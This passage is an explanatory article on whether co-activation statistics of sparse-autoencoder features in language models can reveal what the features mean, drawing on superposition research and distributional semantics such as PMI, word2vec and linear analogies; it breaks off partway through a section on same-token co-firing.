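# Can co-activation patterns alone reveal what a learned feature represents?

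## What is a dictionary feature, and what counts as knowing its meaning?

A language model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the layer's activations. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such models and try to find out what these numbers represent. One widely used method rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a large fixed set, called a dictionary. Each component is a dictionary feature, or "feature" for short, and it fires on a token when it has a non-zero share in that token's sum.

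This procedure produces features that are numbered but not named. A person or another model then has to work out what each one represents, normally by looking at the text on which it fires and its effect on the network's output. Some features also fire on the same tokens, or in the same passages, far more often than they would by chance. How much could someone learn about a feature's meaning from this co-activation alone, without seeing the text or the output? Linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers have each faced a version of this question.

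### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A single neuron, which is one number in the list, is often a poor unit to interpret, though it would be the simplest. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect, which had to represent five properties with two numbers. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each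 property was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, even a single property also produces a false signal along the directions that overlap with its own. A network can filter out small false signals, but when several properties occur together their false signals can add up, and the activations may then fit more than one combination of properties. This happens less often when the properties are rarer, so more of them can share the space.

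A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a device for undoing the packing. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a firing strength for each feature, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's decoder direction dᵢ and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt vector x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training lowers the average of

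‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared distance penalises bad copies. The sum penalises firing, and the constant λ sets how heavily.

A small example has activations of two numbers and three features whose directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this layout. The encoder uses the same three directions and no biases. For x = (2, 0), the encoder's products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which matches x exactly. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild x exactly, but the penalty would be 5λ instead of 2λ, so it favours the account with one feature. If all three properties are equally present, the directions cancel and x = (0, 0). Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder of any kind can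 distinguish this input from one on which none of the properties is present.

Co-occurrence therefore affects the code before any analyst counts it, and it also affects the dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two properties always occur together in the data, training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them, and a single feature may represent both.

Real dictionaries are much larger than this one. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and on average fewer than 300 features fired on each token.

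### How features get their labels

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A probe is ordinarily trained to detect a property named in advance, but an SAE's features are labelled only after they are learned. Researchers usually do this by reading the text on which a feature is active and then testing how the feature affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues followed this method for a feature they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script accounts for 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The feature also raises the odds that the model predicts Arabic characters, and setting it to zero made predictions on Arabic text worse. Templeton and colleagues similarly say that the labelled concept should reliably be present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature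 should change the model's behaviour to match.

### The analyst and feature 4,071

Suppose an analyst receives a firing record, a table with one column for each of the 4,096 features in a dictionary and one row for each of ten million tokens. A cell holds 1 if the feature fired on that token and 0 if it did not. The analyst has to say what feature 4,071 is about without seeing the text or having access to the model.

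A feature's column number doesn't indicate its meaning. In a position paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) count two dictionaries as equivalent when their features match after reordering and rescaling, so another training run could put the same feature in a different column. The set-up, which excludes example texts, is strict but plausible. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that such texts can be nearly impossible to obtain when the data behind a feature are not public.

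How well the analyst can do depends on how much of the table they use, and it helps to arrange the evidence in ordered levels.

Firing rates are the weakest evidence of what a feature means. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand might be about Arabic script, tax law, or almost anything else that is about as common. Sometimes the rate shows that there are no activations to interpret, as with the about 65 per cent of features in the largest of the Claude dictionaries that never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

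Next, the analyst can count the tokens on which each pair of features fires together. With 4,096 features, there are 8,386,560 pairs. Measures such as pointwise mutual information turn these counts into scores. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two features fire together and how often they would if they were independent. From the scores, the analyst can list feature 4,071's close neighbours and the features that fire with it less often than expected by chance.

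The full firing record holds more than the pairs do. Here are two tiny records, each with three features and four tokens:

| Token | Features firing in record A | Features firing in record B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 4 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |

In both records, every feature fires twice and every pair fires together once, so the rates and pairwise counts are identical. But all three features fire together only in B. *Hyperbolic embedding of higher-order simplicial networks* (2026) gives the everyday example of an article with three co-authors, which a network of pairs cannot distinguish from three articles by two authors each.

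Counting which pairs of neurons fire together can miss gaps in the space they represent. Place cells, for example, are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular region of its surroundings. *Combinatorics of Place Cell Coactivity and Hippocampal Maps* (2015) illustrates three such regions that overlap in pairs but have no spot common to all three. Regions arranged this way can enclose a gap. To keep track of larger groups as well as pairs, neuroscientists use a simplicial complex, a list of co-firing groups in which every subset of a listed group is also listed. *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex* (2016) reviews its use on neural data.

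Even the full table of ones and zeros leaves out how strongly a feature fired, which is useful evidence of what the feature represents. Only 25 per cent of the tokens that barely activate the Arabic feature are Arabic, compared with 98 per cent of those with an activation above 5.

The most informative data that still counts as co-activation includes the order in which features fire. If the rows stay in reading order, an analyst can see which features stay active over consecutive tokens and where whole groups of them change. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers spliced together a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, then plotted the eight most active features. Different features switched on and off at the joins, though a few kept firing into later, unrelated text. This type of SAE is trained to keep features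 steady across nearby tokens, which explains some of the smoothness.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) let training set a persistence value for each feature, then picked out the features that were slowest to change. A simple classifier using only those features predicted the subject of the text nearly as well as one using features chosen with subject labels. This is encouraging for an analyst who knows when each feature fires, since choosing the slow features required no labels. But the classifier still needed labelled subjects to learn from, and the persistence values came from reconstructing the model's activations, which the analyst does not have.

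### Evidence beyond the firing record

A test of co-activation alone has to exclude decoder directions, even though they come with the dictionary and need no text. A decoder direction locates a feature inside the network's own space, and multiplying it by the network's output weights gives a list of the tokens it promotes. For one feature of Google's Gemma-2 model, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, obtained "hair", "Hair" and "hairs". An analyst with the directions and the output weights is therefore using information about words as well as co-activation. Input text more obviously provides such information, so it is excluded too.

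Interventions are the remaining kind of evidence. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, even a good record of observations cannot replace them. They gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that an association-based method ranked first for the task barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, so it proves little by itself, but a general argument supports the same conclusion.

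The rest of the network can be treated as a function F from activations to an output. If we add to F a term that is zero at every activation the data produce but slopes in some direction the data never explore, every statistic computed from observations stays the same. Yet the effect of pushing the activations in that direction can take any value, positive or negative, depending on the term we add. The argument requires the push to leave the range of variation in the data. It also concerns what can be inferred from observations when many functions F are possible; someone with the actual network can measure the effect. Guo and colleagues include both activations and outputs in their observations, which is far more information than a firing record, so an analyst who has only that record is in an even worse position.

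### What would count as an answer

The analyst could give three increasingly ambitious answers about a feature. The first is which features it is related to. Feature 4,071, for example, might fire with features 212 and 3,306 and almost never with feature 90. The second is the structure these relationships form. Feature 4,071 might be one of seven features that follow each other in a ring, or a special case of a broader feature that fires whenever it does. The third is what the feature represents, such as Tuesday. Getting one answer right does not guarantee getting the next. The analyst could correctly identify the ring of seven without knowing that it represents the days of the week.

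Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the network and for a property of the input. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property its content. What makes a vehicle carry a particular content is disputed, and "represents" has at least three senses that are relevant to feature 4,071.

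In the loosest sense, a feature represents whatever it covaries with. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, finds this usage common in machine learning and explains why it doesn't settle what a feature represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one covaries with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object in the world, and a bit of texture, so on this usage it represents all three. A feature can also never be mistaken on this usage, because a face detector that also fires at electrical outlets counts as representing "face or outlet".

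In a stricter sense, a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, meaning what its firing causes later in the network. Some philosophers require covariation, use, and that the state be able to misrepresent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three conditions, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts only the first two.

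A feature's meaning can also be the label a person would give it, which depends on the person's concepts as well as on the feature. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, discovers a chemical structure that matters for its predictions and that nobody yet understands. A feature for that structure would covary with it and contribute to the predictions, but no one would have a word for it.

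In ordinary features too, what a feature covaries with can differ from how the model uses it. Arad and colleagues gave features in Gemma-2 two scores, each with a minimum of 0. The input score measures how well the words a feature promotes match the words that activate it. The output score measures how far amplifying the feature makes the model produce the words it promotes. A feature that fires on "primary" scored 0.82 for input and almost 0 for output, while the "hair" feature scored 0 for input and 0.81 for output. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in early layers mostly had high input scores, and those in late layers mostly had high output scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature whose input and output are both needed to explain it. It fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so the label "business rivalry"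 would fit the text that activates it but would describe its effect poorly.

For feature 4,071, the first sense of meaning to aim for is covariation, because a firing record shows how features covary with each other, though not how they covary with the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also provide a usable test for a proposed label. They give the label to a language model, which writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature fires more strongly on average for the first five. This is a low bar, since the label "foreign languages" might well pass even if feature 4,071 is specifically about Arabic script.

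## How do co-occurrence counts become a measure of meaning?

Linguists inferred meaning from co-occurrence decades before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. They counted words in text, while the analyst counts features in a firing record, but much of the arithmetic carries over. So does the assumption behind it, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. Lenci and Sahlgren state it in the textbook *Distributional Semantics*: "Lexemes with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings." A lexeme is a word in the dictionary sense, so "run" and "running" count as one.

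### Evidence of meaning, or meaning itself?

The linguist Zellig Harris defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, and an environment as the other elements that occur with the word, each in its position. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, "oculist" occurs in almost the same sentences as "eye-doctor" but shares far fewer with "lawyer", which seldom fits in sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris also suggested asking speakers which words could replace "oculist" in a given sentence, without asking which words mean the same. But he thought that nobody could list everything a word occurs with, or fully define its meaning from such a list, and that comparing two distributions gives only a rough measure of how much two meanings differ.

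The slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. He was writing about the word "ass", which often follows "you silly" or "don't be such an". Similarly, "cows" goes with "milk" and "tigresses" does not, which is already a difference between the two words. But Firth considered this habitual company only part of a word's meaning. A full account also had to cover the situation, including who was speaking, which objects were relevant and what effect the words had. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read Firth and Harris closely and find that they held distinct theories of meaning, which differ in many ways. Harris's theory fits the analyst's position better, because a record of when features fire contains nothing that corresponds to Firth's situation.

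The weak form of the distributional hypothesis is that a word's distribution is evidence of its meaning, and the strong form is that the distribution constitutes the meaning, so that describing the distribution leaves nothing to add. In the lecture slides *Distributional Semantics*, Baroni and Boleda credit the linguist Alessandro Lenci with a slightly different division, between a quantitative method for studying meaning and a hypothesis about how meanings arise in the mind.

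Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, defends something close to the strong form, but only for what he calls linguistic meaning. He takes this notion from Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a sign's value within a language consists of its differences from the other signs. The French "mouton" and the English "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but they differ in value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. Sahlgren's argument does not cover how words refer to things such as the animal.

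Even a successful defence of the strong form might therefore not help with feature 4,071, because the analyst wants to know what the feature covaries with in the text, and that is closer to the animal than to the value. The weak form is enough to justify collecting the counts. The philosophical arguments about grounding address whether the strong form could also be true of reference.

### Four ways to score a pair

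Suppose the analyst divides the record into 10,000 blocks of text and counts a feature as firing in a block if it fires on any token there. Feature A fires in 200 blocks, feature B in 100, and both fire in 50. If the two were independent, A would be expected to fire in 2 per cent of B's blocks, or 2 blocks, so the observed 50 is 25 times the number expected by chance.

There are several ways to turn these counts into a score. In the formulas below, N is the total number of blocks, a is the number in which the first feature fires, b is the number in which the second fires, and j is the number in which both fire.

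| Measure | Formula | Score for A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log₂(jN / ab) | 4.6 bits |
| Normalised PMI | PMI / log₂(N / j) | 0.61 |
| Phi coefficient | (jN − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b)) | 0.34 |
| Jaccard similarity | j / (a + b − j) | 0.20 |

For A and B, PMI is log₂(25). A PMI of zero means the features fire independently, and each extra bit doubles the ratio of observed to expected joint firings. Normalised PMI divides PMI by its highest possible value for the same number of joint firings, so two features score 1 if neither ever fires without the other. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of ones and zeros. Jaccard similarity is the number of blocks with both features divided by the number with at least one.

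These measures can rank pairs very differently. Two features that each fire only once, in the same block, have a PMI of 13.3 bits. Two features that fire together in 1,000 blocks and never apart have a PMI of only 3.3 bits, although the evidence that they are connected is much stronger. The other three measures give both pairs a score of 1, which is fairer but still doesn't distinguish one co-occurrence from a thousand. An analyst therefore needs a minimum count as well as a score.

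PMI also depends on how much unrelated text is in the record. If someone adds 90,000 blocks in which neither A nor B fires, their PMI rises from 4.6 to 8.0 bits, while phi rises only from 0.34 to 0.35 and Jaccard similarity stays at 0.20. But Jaccard similarity is always low when one item is much rarer than the other. *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association* (Chaudhari, Damani and Laxman, 2010) mentions "anomochilidae", the name of the dwarf pipe snakes. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the Wikipedia pages that contain "snake" also contain this word, so the pair's Jaccard similarity must be below 0.001, even if every page that contains "anomochilidae" also contains "snake".

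Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. If A and B had never fired together, that would be weak evidence that they exclude each other, because two independent features with the same firing rates would have about a 13 per cent chance of never firing together. Most dictionary features are rare, so it takes a very long record to show that two of them fire together less often than independent features would.

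None of the four scores indicates what A and B are about. A could be a feature for chess and B one for bishops, with half of B's blocks about chess and the other half about the clergy. Or A could be a feature for goalkeepers and B one for penalties, with half of B's blocks about football and the other half about fines. The counts would be 200, 100 and 50 in both cases, so every measure computed from them would be the same.

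### Firing together and keeping the same company

The scores so far measure first-order similarity, which is how much two items occur together. Second-order similarity is how much they occur with the same other items. A pair can have either kind of similarity without the other, and Sahlgren argues that the two capture different relations between words. In "the wolf is hungry", "wolf" and "hungry" occur together because they combine to make a statement. "Hungry" and "thirsty" need not occur together, but they are related because either could fill the same place in the sentence.

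Synonyms show the difference most clearly. A writer who has chosen "oculist" has little reason to use "eye-doctor" as well. Harris in fact defined synonyms as words with almost identical environments, except chiefly for sentences that contain both, such as one explaining that an oculist is just an eye-doctor with a fancier title. Imagine that "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer" each occur in 100 of 10,000 blocks, and that they share blocks with three other words as follows:

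| | "eyes" | "prescription" | "court" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "oculist" | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| "eye-doctor" | 38 | 22 | 1 |
| "lawyer" | 1 | 1 | 45 |

If "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur together in one block, they co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is zero. To measure their second-order similarity, the analyst treats each row as a vector and computes the cosine between the two rows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.998 for "oculist" and "eye-doctor" and 0.03 for "oculist" and "lawyer". Two dictionary features that split the cases of a single property between them would show the same pattern, and an analyst who looked only at which features fire together would miss the connection.

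Researchers usually fill the rows with association scores because very common words dominate raw counts. A popular choice is positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) justify this intuitively by noting that people easily associate "Canada" with "snow" but would hardly think of "desert" as a word that doesn't go with it. They also point out that verbs are similar in that they rarely follow words like "the", so discarding negative values loses information about grammar.

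The choice of measure depends on which kind of similarity the analyst wants. Chaudhari and colleagues scored word pairs directly by their co-occurrence in 2.7 million Wikipedia articles, and PMI did poorly when tested against standard lists of associated words. One of the two best measures was Ochiai, j / √(ab), which for rare items is almost the same as phi (0.35 for A and B). Levy and Goldberg, however, cite systematic comparisons in which PMI, and especially positive PMI, gave the best results on word similarity. The findings are compatible because those comparisons used PMI scores as the entries in each word's row and then compared whole rows. A single PMI score can be very inaccurate for a rare pair, but that matters less when it is one entry among thousands.

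The size of the blocks matters too. Sahlgren quotes the computational linguist Gerda Ruge's warning that nearly every term can co-occur with every other in a whole document, so a joint occurrence may mean nothing. He suggests that a clause or a sentence is a more natural unit for language. The analyst's record has no sentence boundaries, but the analyst can still choose to count joint firings on one token or over a longer stretch.

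### What word2vec learns from the counts

A table of PMI scores for every pair of words in a large vocabulary is unwieldy. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, instead gives each word a vector of a few hundred numbers, learned by training on a guessing task. Although PMI is not an explicit part of word2vec's design, Levy and Goldberg showed that it computes PMI if the vectors are long enough.

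The program reads through a text and collects pairs of a word and a nearby context word. For each real pair, it makes k false ones by keeping the word and drawing the context word at random. Every word has a vector **w** and every context word has a vector **c**. The program estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = **w**·**c** is the dot product of the two vectors. Training adjusts the vectors to make this probability high for real pairs and low for false ones.

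Take one particular pair that occurs j times in the text, where chance would predict m times. It then turns up about km times among the false pairs, and its contribution to the training objective is

j log σ(x) + km log σ(−x).

This is highest where its slope is zero, which means j σ(−x) = km σ(x). Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = eˣ, it follows that eˣ = j / km, or

x = log(j / m) − log k.

The first term is the PMI of the pair, and the second is the same for all pairs. With 50 real occurrences, 2 expected and k = 5, the best dot product is log 5, or about 1.6 in natural logarithms. The dot products of all the word vectors with all the context vectors form a table, so word2vec in effect factorises a shifted PMI matrix, meaning that it finds two smaller tables whose product is the large one.

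The derivation assumes each dot product can take its best value independently of the others. Vectors of a few hundred numbers can't do this for a real vocabulary (Levy and Goldberg's had 189,533 terms), so word2vec must learn a compressed version of the table, and the derivation does not specify which. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, tested the version with the smallest squared error, using 10,000 words, vectors of 200 numbers and two billion tokens of Wikipedia. It got 8.4 per cent of a standard analogy test right, while word2vec got 68.0. It does badly because pairs that almost never occur together have a hugely negative PMI, or minus infinity if they never do, and minimising squared error uses most of the vectors' capacity to fit those pairs.

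Karkada and colleagues instead simplified word2vec's training objective slightly, until they could solve it exactly. The solution is a compressed version of a different table, whose entry for a pair is, in its simplest form,

(j − m) / ½(j + m).

This measure is close to PMI when j and m are similar, but it stays between −2 and 2. A pair that occurs together 50 times, when 2 would be expected by chance, scores 1.85, and a pair that never occurs together scores −2 instead of minus infinity. Factorising this table directly gave 66.3 per cent accuracy on the analogies, nearly as good as word2vec.

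The solution also shows what the compression keeps. Any symmetric table of this kind is a sum of simple patterns called eigenmodes. Each eigenmode gives every word a positive or negative score, and contributes to the entry for two words in proportion to the product of their scores. The simplified model learns the eigenmodes one at a time, starting with the largest, until the vectors have no room for more. On Wikipedia, the words closest to the first eigenmode were names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary". Those closest to the second included "government", "council" and "national", and those closest to the third included "adjacent", "located" and "road". Karkada and colleagues call these topics biography, government and geography. By the hundredth eigenmode, the words no longer had an obvious theme.

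This calculation uses only the co-occurrence counts of words, so an analyst could also run it on a record of feature firings. It would not take long, since building and factorising the table for 10,000 words took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. The result would be a vector for each feature and a list of eigenmodes, the largest of which might well correspond to broad topics.

### Why king minus man plus woman gives queen

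Word vectors are best known for completing analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is often "queen". Surprisingly, this property follows from counts of which words occur near each other. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation simple enough to check by hand.

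Their model describes each word by a list of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, it multiplies the chance that two words occur together by 1 + s if they agree on the attribute and by 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. PMI is a logarithm, which turns these multiplications into additions, so each attribute adds a separate term to the pair's PMI.

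Suppose royalty has strength 0.6. "Throne" agrees with "king" on royalty and disagrees with "man", so its PMI with "king" is higher by log₂(1.6 / 0.4), which is 2 bits. For a word that isn't royal, the PMI with "king" is lower by 2 bits. Gender makes no difference here, because "king" and "man" have the same gender and its contribution cancels. But the calculation is identical for "queen" and "woman". The row of PMI scores for "king" minus the row for "man" therefore equals the row for "queen" minus the row for "woman", and rearranging gives the analogy. Without the logarithm, the contributions multiply instead of adding and do not cancel in this way. On Wikipedia text, too, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from the logarithm completed analogies better than vectors built from the plain ratio. (They added a small constant before taking it, which prevents infinite values.)

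The earlier *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) also derives analogies from PMI, but its main theorem assumes vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly. The attribute model explains why vectors with few dimensions are enough. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries, but the PMI matrix has a rank of at most nine, so at most nine eigenmodes capture all of it.

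This also explains why, in earlier experiments, analogies between male and female words survived the deletion of every sentence in which "king" occurs with "queen", "man" with "woman", and so on. In the eight-attribute model, these pairs fill only 256 of the 65,536 entries, and co-occurrences with all the other words still carry information about gender. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on Wikipedia counts and found little loss of accuracy. The relation between two features can likewise show up in how they fire with thousands of others, so a few unreliable pair counts need not obscure it, and the two features need not fire together at all.

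Real vocabularies don't fully fit the model. Korchinski and colleagues note that a word like "bank" has several meanings, so its counts combine those of each meaning, and that some attributes form hierarchies instead of varying independently. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that average co-occurrence falls quickly towards zero as two words get further apart in a taxonomy. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives curved arrangements for attributes that vary continuously, such as a circle of months for the time of year.

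### Opposites and associates

A method that finds words used in similar contexts will also find opposites. "Hot" and "cold" both occur with "water", "weather" and "tap", and either can replace the other in most sentences, so their rows of co-occurrence counts are similar. Sahlgren accepts that simple distributional models cannot distinguish synonyms from antonyms, but he does not consider this a serious fault, because people asked to rate how similar two words are do so quickly and largely agree, without being told which kind of similarity to consider. The problem is more serious for labelling features. A feature for praise and a feature for complaints might both fire with features for food, service and prices, and an analyst who gave one of them the other's label would get its meaning backwards.

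Direct co-occurrence also mixes up similarity and relatedness. Bread and butter are similar because both are foods, whereas a baby and a mother are related without being the same sort of thing. Chaudhari and colleagues used separate lists of similar pairs and related pairs, and tested whether the words in each pair occurred within 20 words of each other more often than they would if each document were randomly ordered. Their strictest setting picked out "bread" and "butter" from the first list, and "baby" and "mother" from the second. A looser setting found "tiger" and "carnivore", but also "forest" and "graveyard". A pair's score doesn't show whether one thing is a kind of the other, a part of it, or just often found nearby.

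Even on analogies, where the vectors do well, word2vec scored only 68.0 per cent, with a vocabulary of common words and two billion tokens to learn from. The analyst's record is 200 times smaller, at ten million tokens.

### Words arrive with their names

All of these successes depend on knowing what the words mean, and the analyst doesn't have that knowledge about learned features. When the arithmetic on "king", "man" and "woman" leads to "queen", the answer is impressive because the reader knows what a queen is. Someone who knew the words also had to write the 19,544 questions in the standard test and mark the answers. With numbered features, the same arithmetic might start from features 12, 880 and 2,045 and lead to feature 3,316. The analyst would learn that the four vectors form a parallelogram, which shows how the features are related, but not that the features have anything to do with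 royalty or gender.

Karkada and colleagues could call the first eigenmode "biography" because the words nearest to it were people's names. An analyst with only co-activation patterns would find a group of features with high scores on the largest eigenmode and could reasonably guess that they share some broad subject, but couldn't tell which one.

Features also differ from words in how they occur together. Only one word can fill a given position in a sentence, so words that could replace each other cannot share it, but dozens or hundreds of features can fire on a single token. Features for citrus fruit and lemons might both fire on "lemon", so firing together could indicate that one feature is a special case of the other. "Wolf" and "hungry" are not related in that way. The distinction between words that combine and words that substitute for each other therefore does not fully apply to features.

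*Distributional Structure* describes how Harris ran into the problem of missing names when he worked on Cherokee verbs. These verbs have scores of prefixes that indicate who is doing what to whom, and it is hard to find a separate piece that means "I" or "you". By comparing which verb forms occur in the same environments, Harris could divide the prefixes into a small set of recurring units. He first identified one of them, {n}, "with undetermined meaning", and later glossed it as roughly "another person, you as first choice". That gloss came from English translations of the verbs in which the unit occurred, not from its distribution.

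## Do features that fire together share a subject?

Features that fire together often share a subject, but what they share depends on how close together two firings must be to count. Features that fire within the same few hundred tokens tend to belong to the same kind of text, such as computer code. Features that fire on the same token more often describe different aspects of one word. Several groups have run these counts on real language models, which gives more direct evidence than studies of words can. But every group used something other than the counts to name the subjects.

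### Clusters over a few hundred tokens

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to the analyst's task. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with an average of 41 firing on each token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each document. They counted two features as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same block with a strength above 1.

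From these counts they computed a phi coefficient for every pair of features and applied spectral clustering. Roughly, this method finds the largest eigenmodes of the table of scores and groups the features that score similarly on them. When they asked for two clusters, they got one for code and mathematics and one for English text, of roughly equal size. When they asked for three, the English cluster mostly split into one for chat and parliamentary debate and one for scientific papers. They also tried Jaccard similarity and three other measures, and found the code and mathematics cluster with all of them.

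The method always returns as many clusters as the user requests, so the clusters' existence proves little. Li and colleagues therefore checked them against the decoder directions, which the clustering had not used. When they clustered the features again by direction alone, the two sets of clusters agreed 954 standard deviations better than they did after random shuffling. A simple classifier could also predict a feature's co-firing cluster from its direction, and it beat the same classifier with random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two groupings match, because with 16,000 features even modest agreement would be many standard deviations from chance.

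The names of the clusters came from the Pile, which records the source of every document. For each block in 10,000 documents, Li and colleagues noted which cluster had the largest share of its features firing, then counted the results by type of document. An analyst with only the firing record could repeat the clustering, place feature 4,071 in one of the clusters, and see that some blocks mainly activate one cluster and some the other. But the analyst could not tell from the clustering which cluster was for code, and even a correct label would be vague, since "English text" covers tax law and many other subjects.

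### Why co-firing features have similar directions

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlapping directions can help when features are correlated, so features that fire together may have similar directions. This isn't obvious, because overlap produced false signals in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which would be a reason to keep features that often fire together well apart.

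Their network receives a list of which words occur in a passage, compresses it into m numbers and tries to rebuild the list. Let fᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is not, and let wᵢ be the direction that the network gives to that word. The rebuilt value for word i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other words and bᵢ is a constant. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference from other words.

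Suppose two words always occur together. The network can give both the same direction, with a length of 1/√2. When both are present, each word's own signal contributes ½ to its rebuilt value and the other word's signal contributes another ½, so both values are exactly 1. If only one word were present, both values would be rebuilt as ½, when they should be 1 and 0. Sharing a direction therefore saves a dimension, but only works for words that occur together. It also suits networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, because the squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1, compared with 2 for separate directions of length one.

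Real words are less tightly linked, but Prieto and colleagues found the same effect when they trained the network on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. "December" helped to rebuild "Christmas". In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words made the network's reconstruction of "Beatles" better than it would have been for that word alone. When the network had only 200 numbers to work with, the directions formed visible clusters for verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 numbers and returned when the researchers added weight decay. (The researchers knew the words from the start and sorted about 4,000 of them into categories with a language model's help, correcting the result by hand. With numbered words, the clusters would still be there, but without the categories.)

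If a language model arranges its directions partly according to what occurs together in its training text, then decoder directions and co-firing are not independent evidence. The agreement Li and colleagues found between them therefore shows that the clusters reflect something in the model, but not that the features in each cluster share a subject.

Similar directions also don't always come from co-firing. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data, and a record of which cities appeared together would not have contained their positions on the map. The network still arranged its directions for the 1,000 cities so that a simple linear readout recovered those positions, because the task required their coordinates.

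### Features that fire on the same token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, studied features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. They counted two features as co-occurring only if they fired on the same token. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity and removed the weaker links until no connected group had more than 200 features. This left most features with no links and the rest in small clusters.

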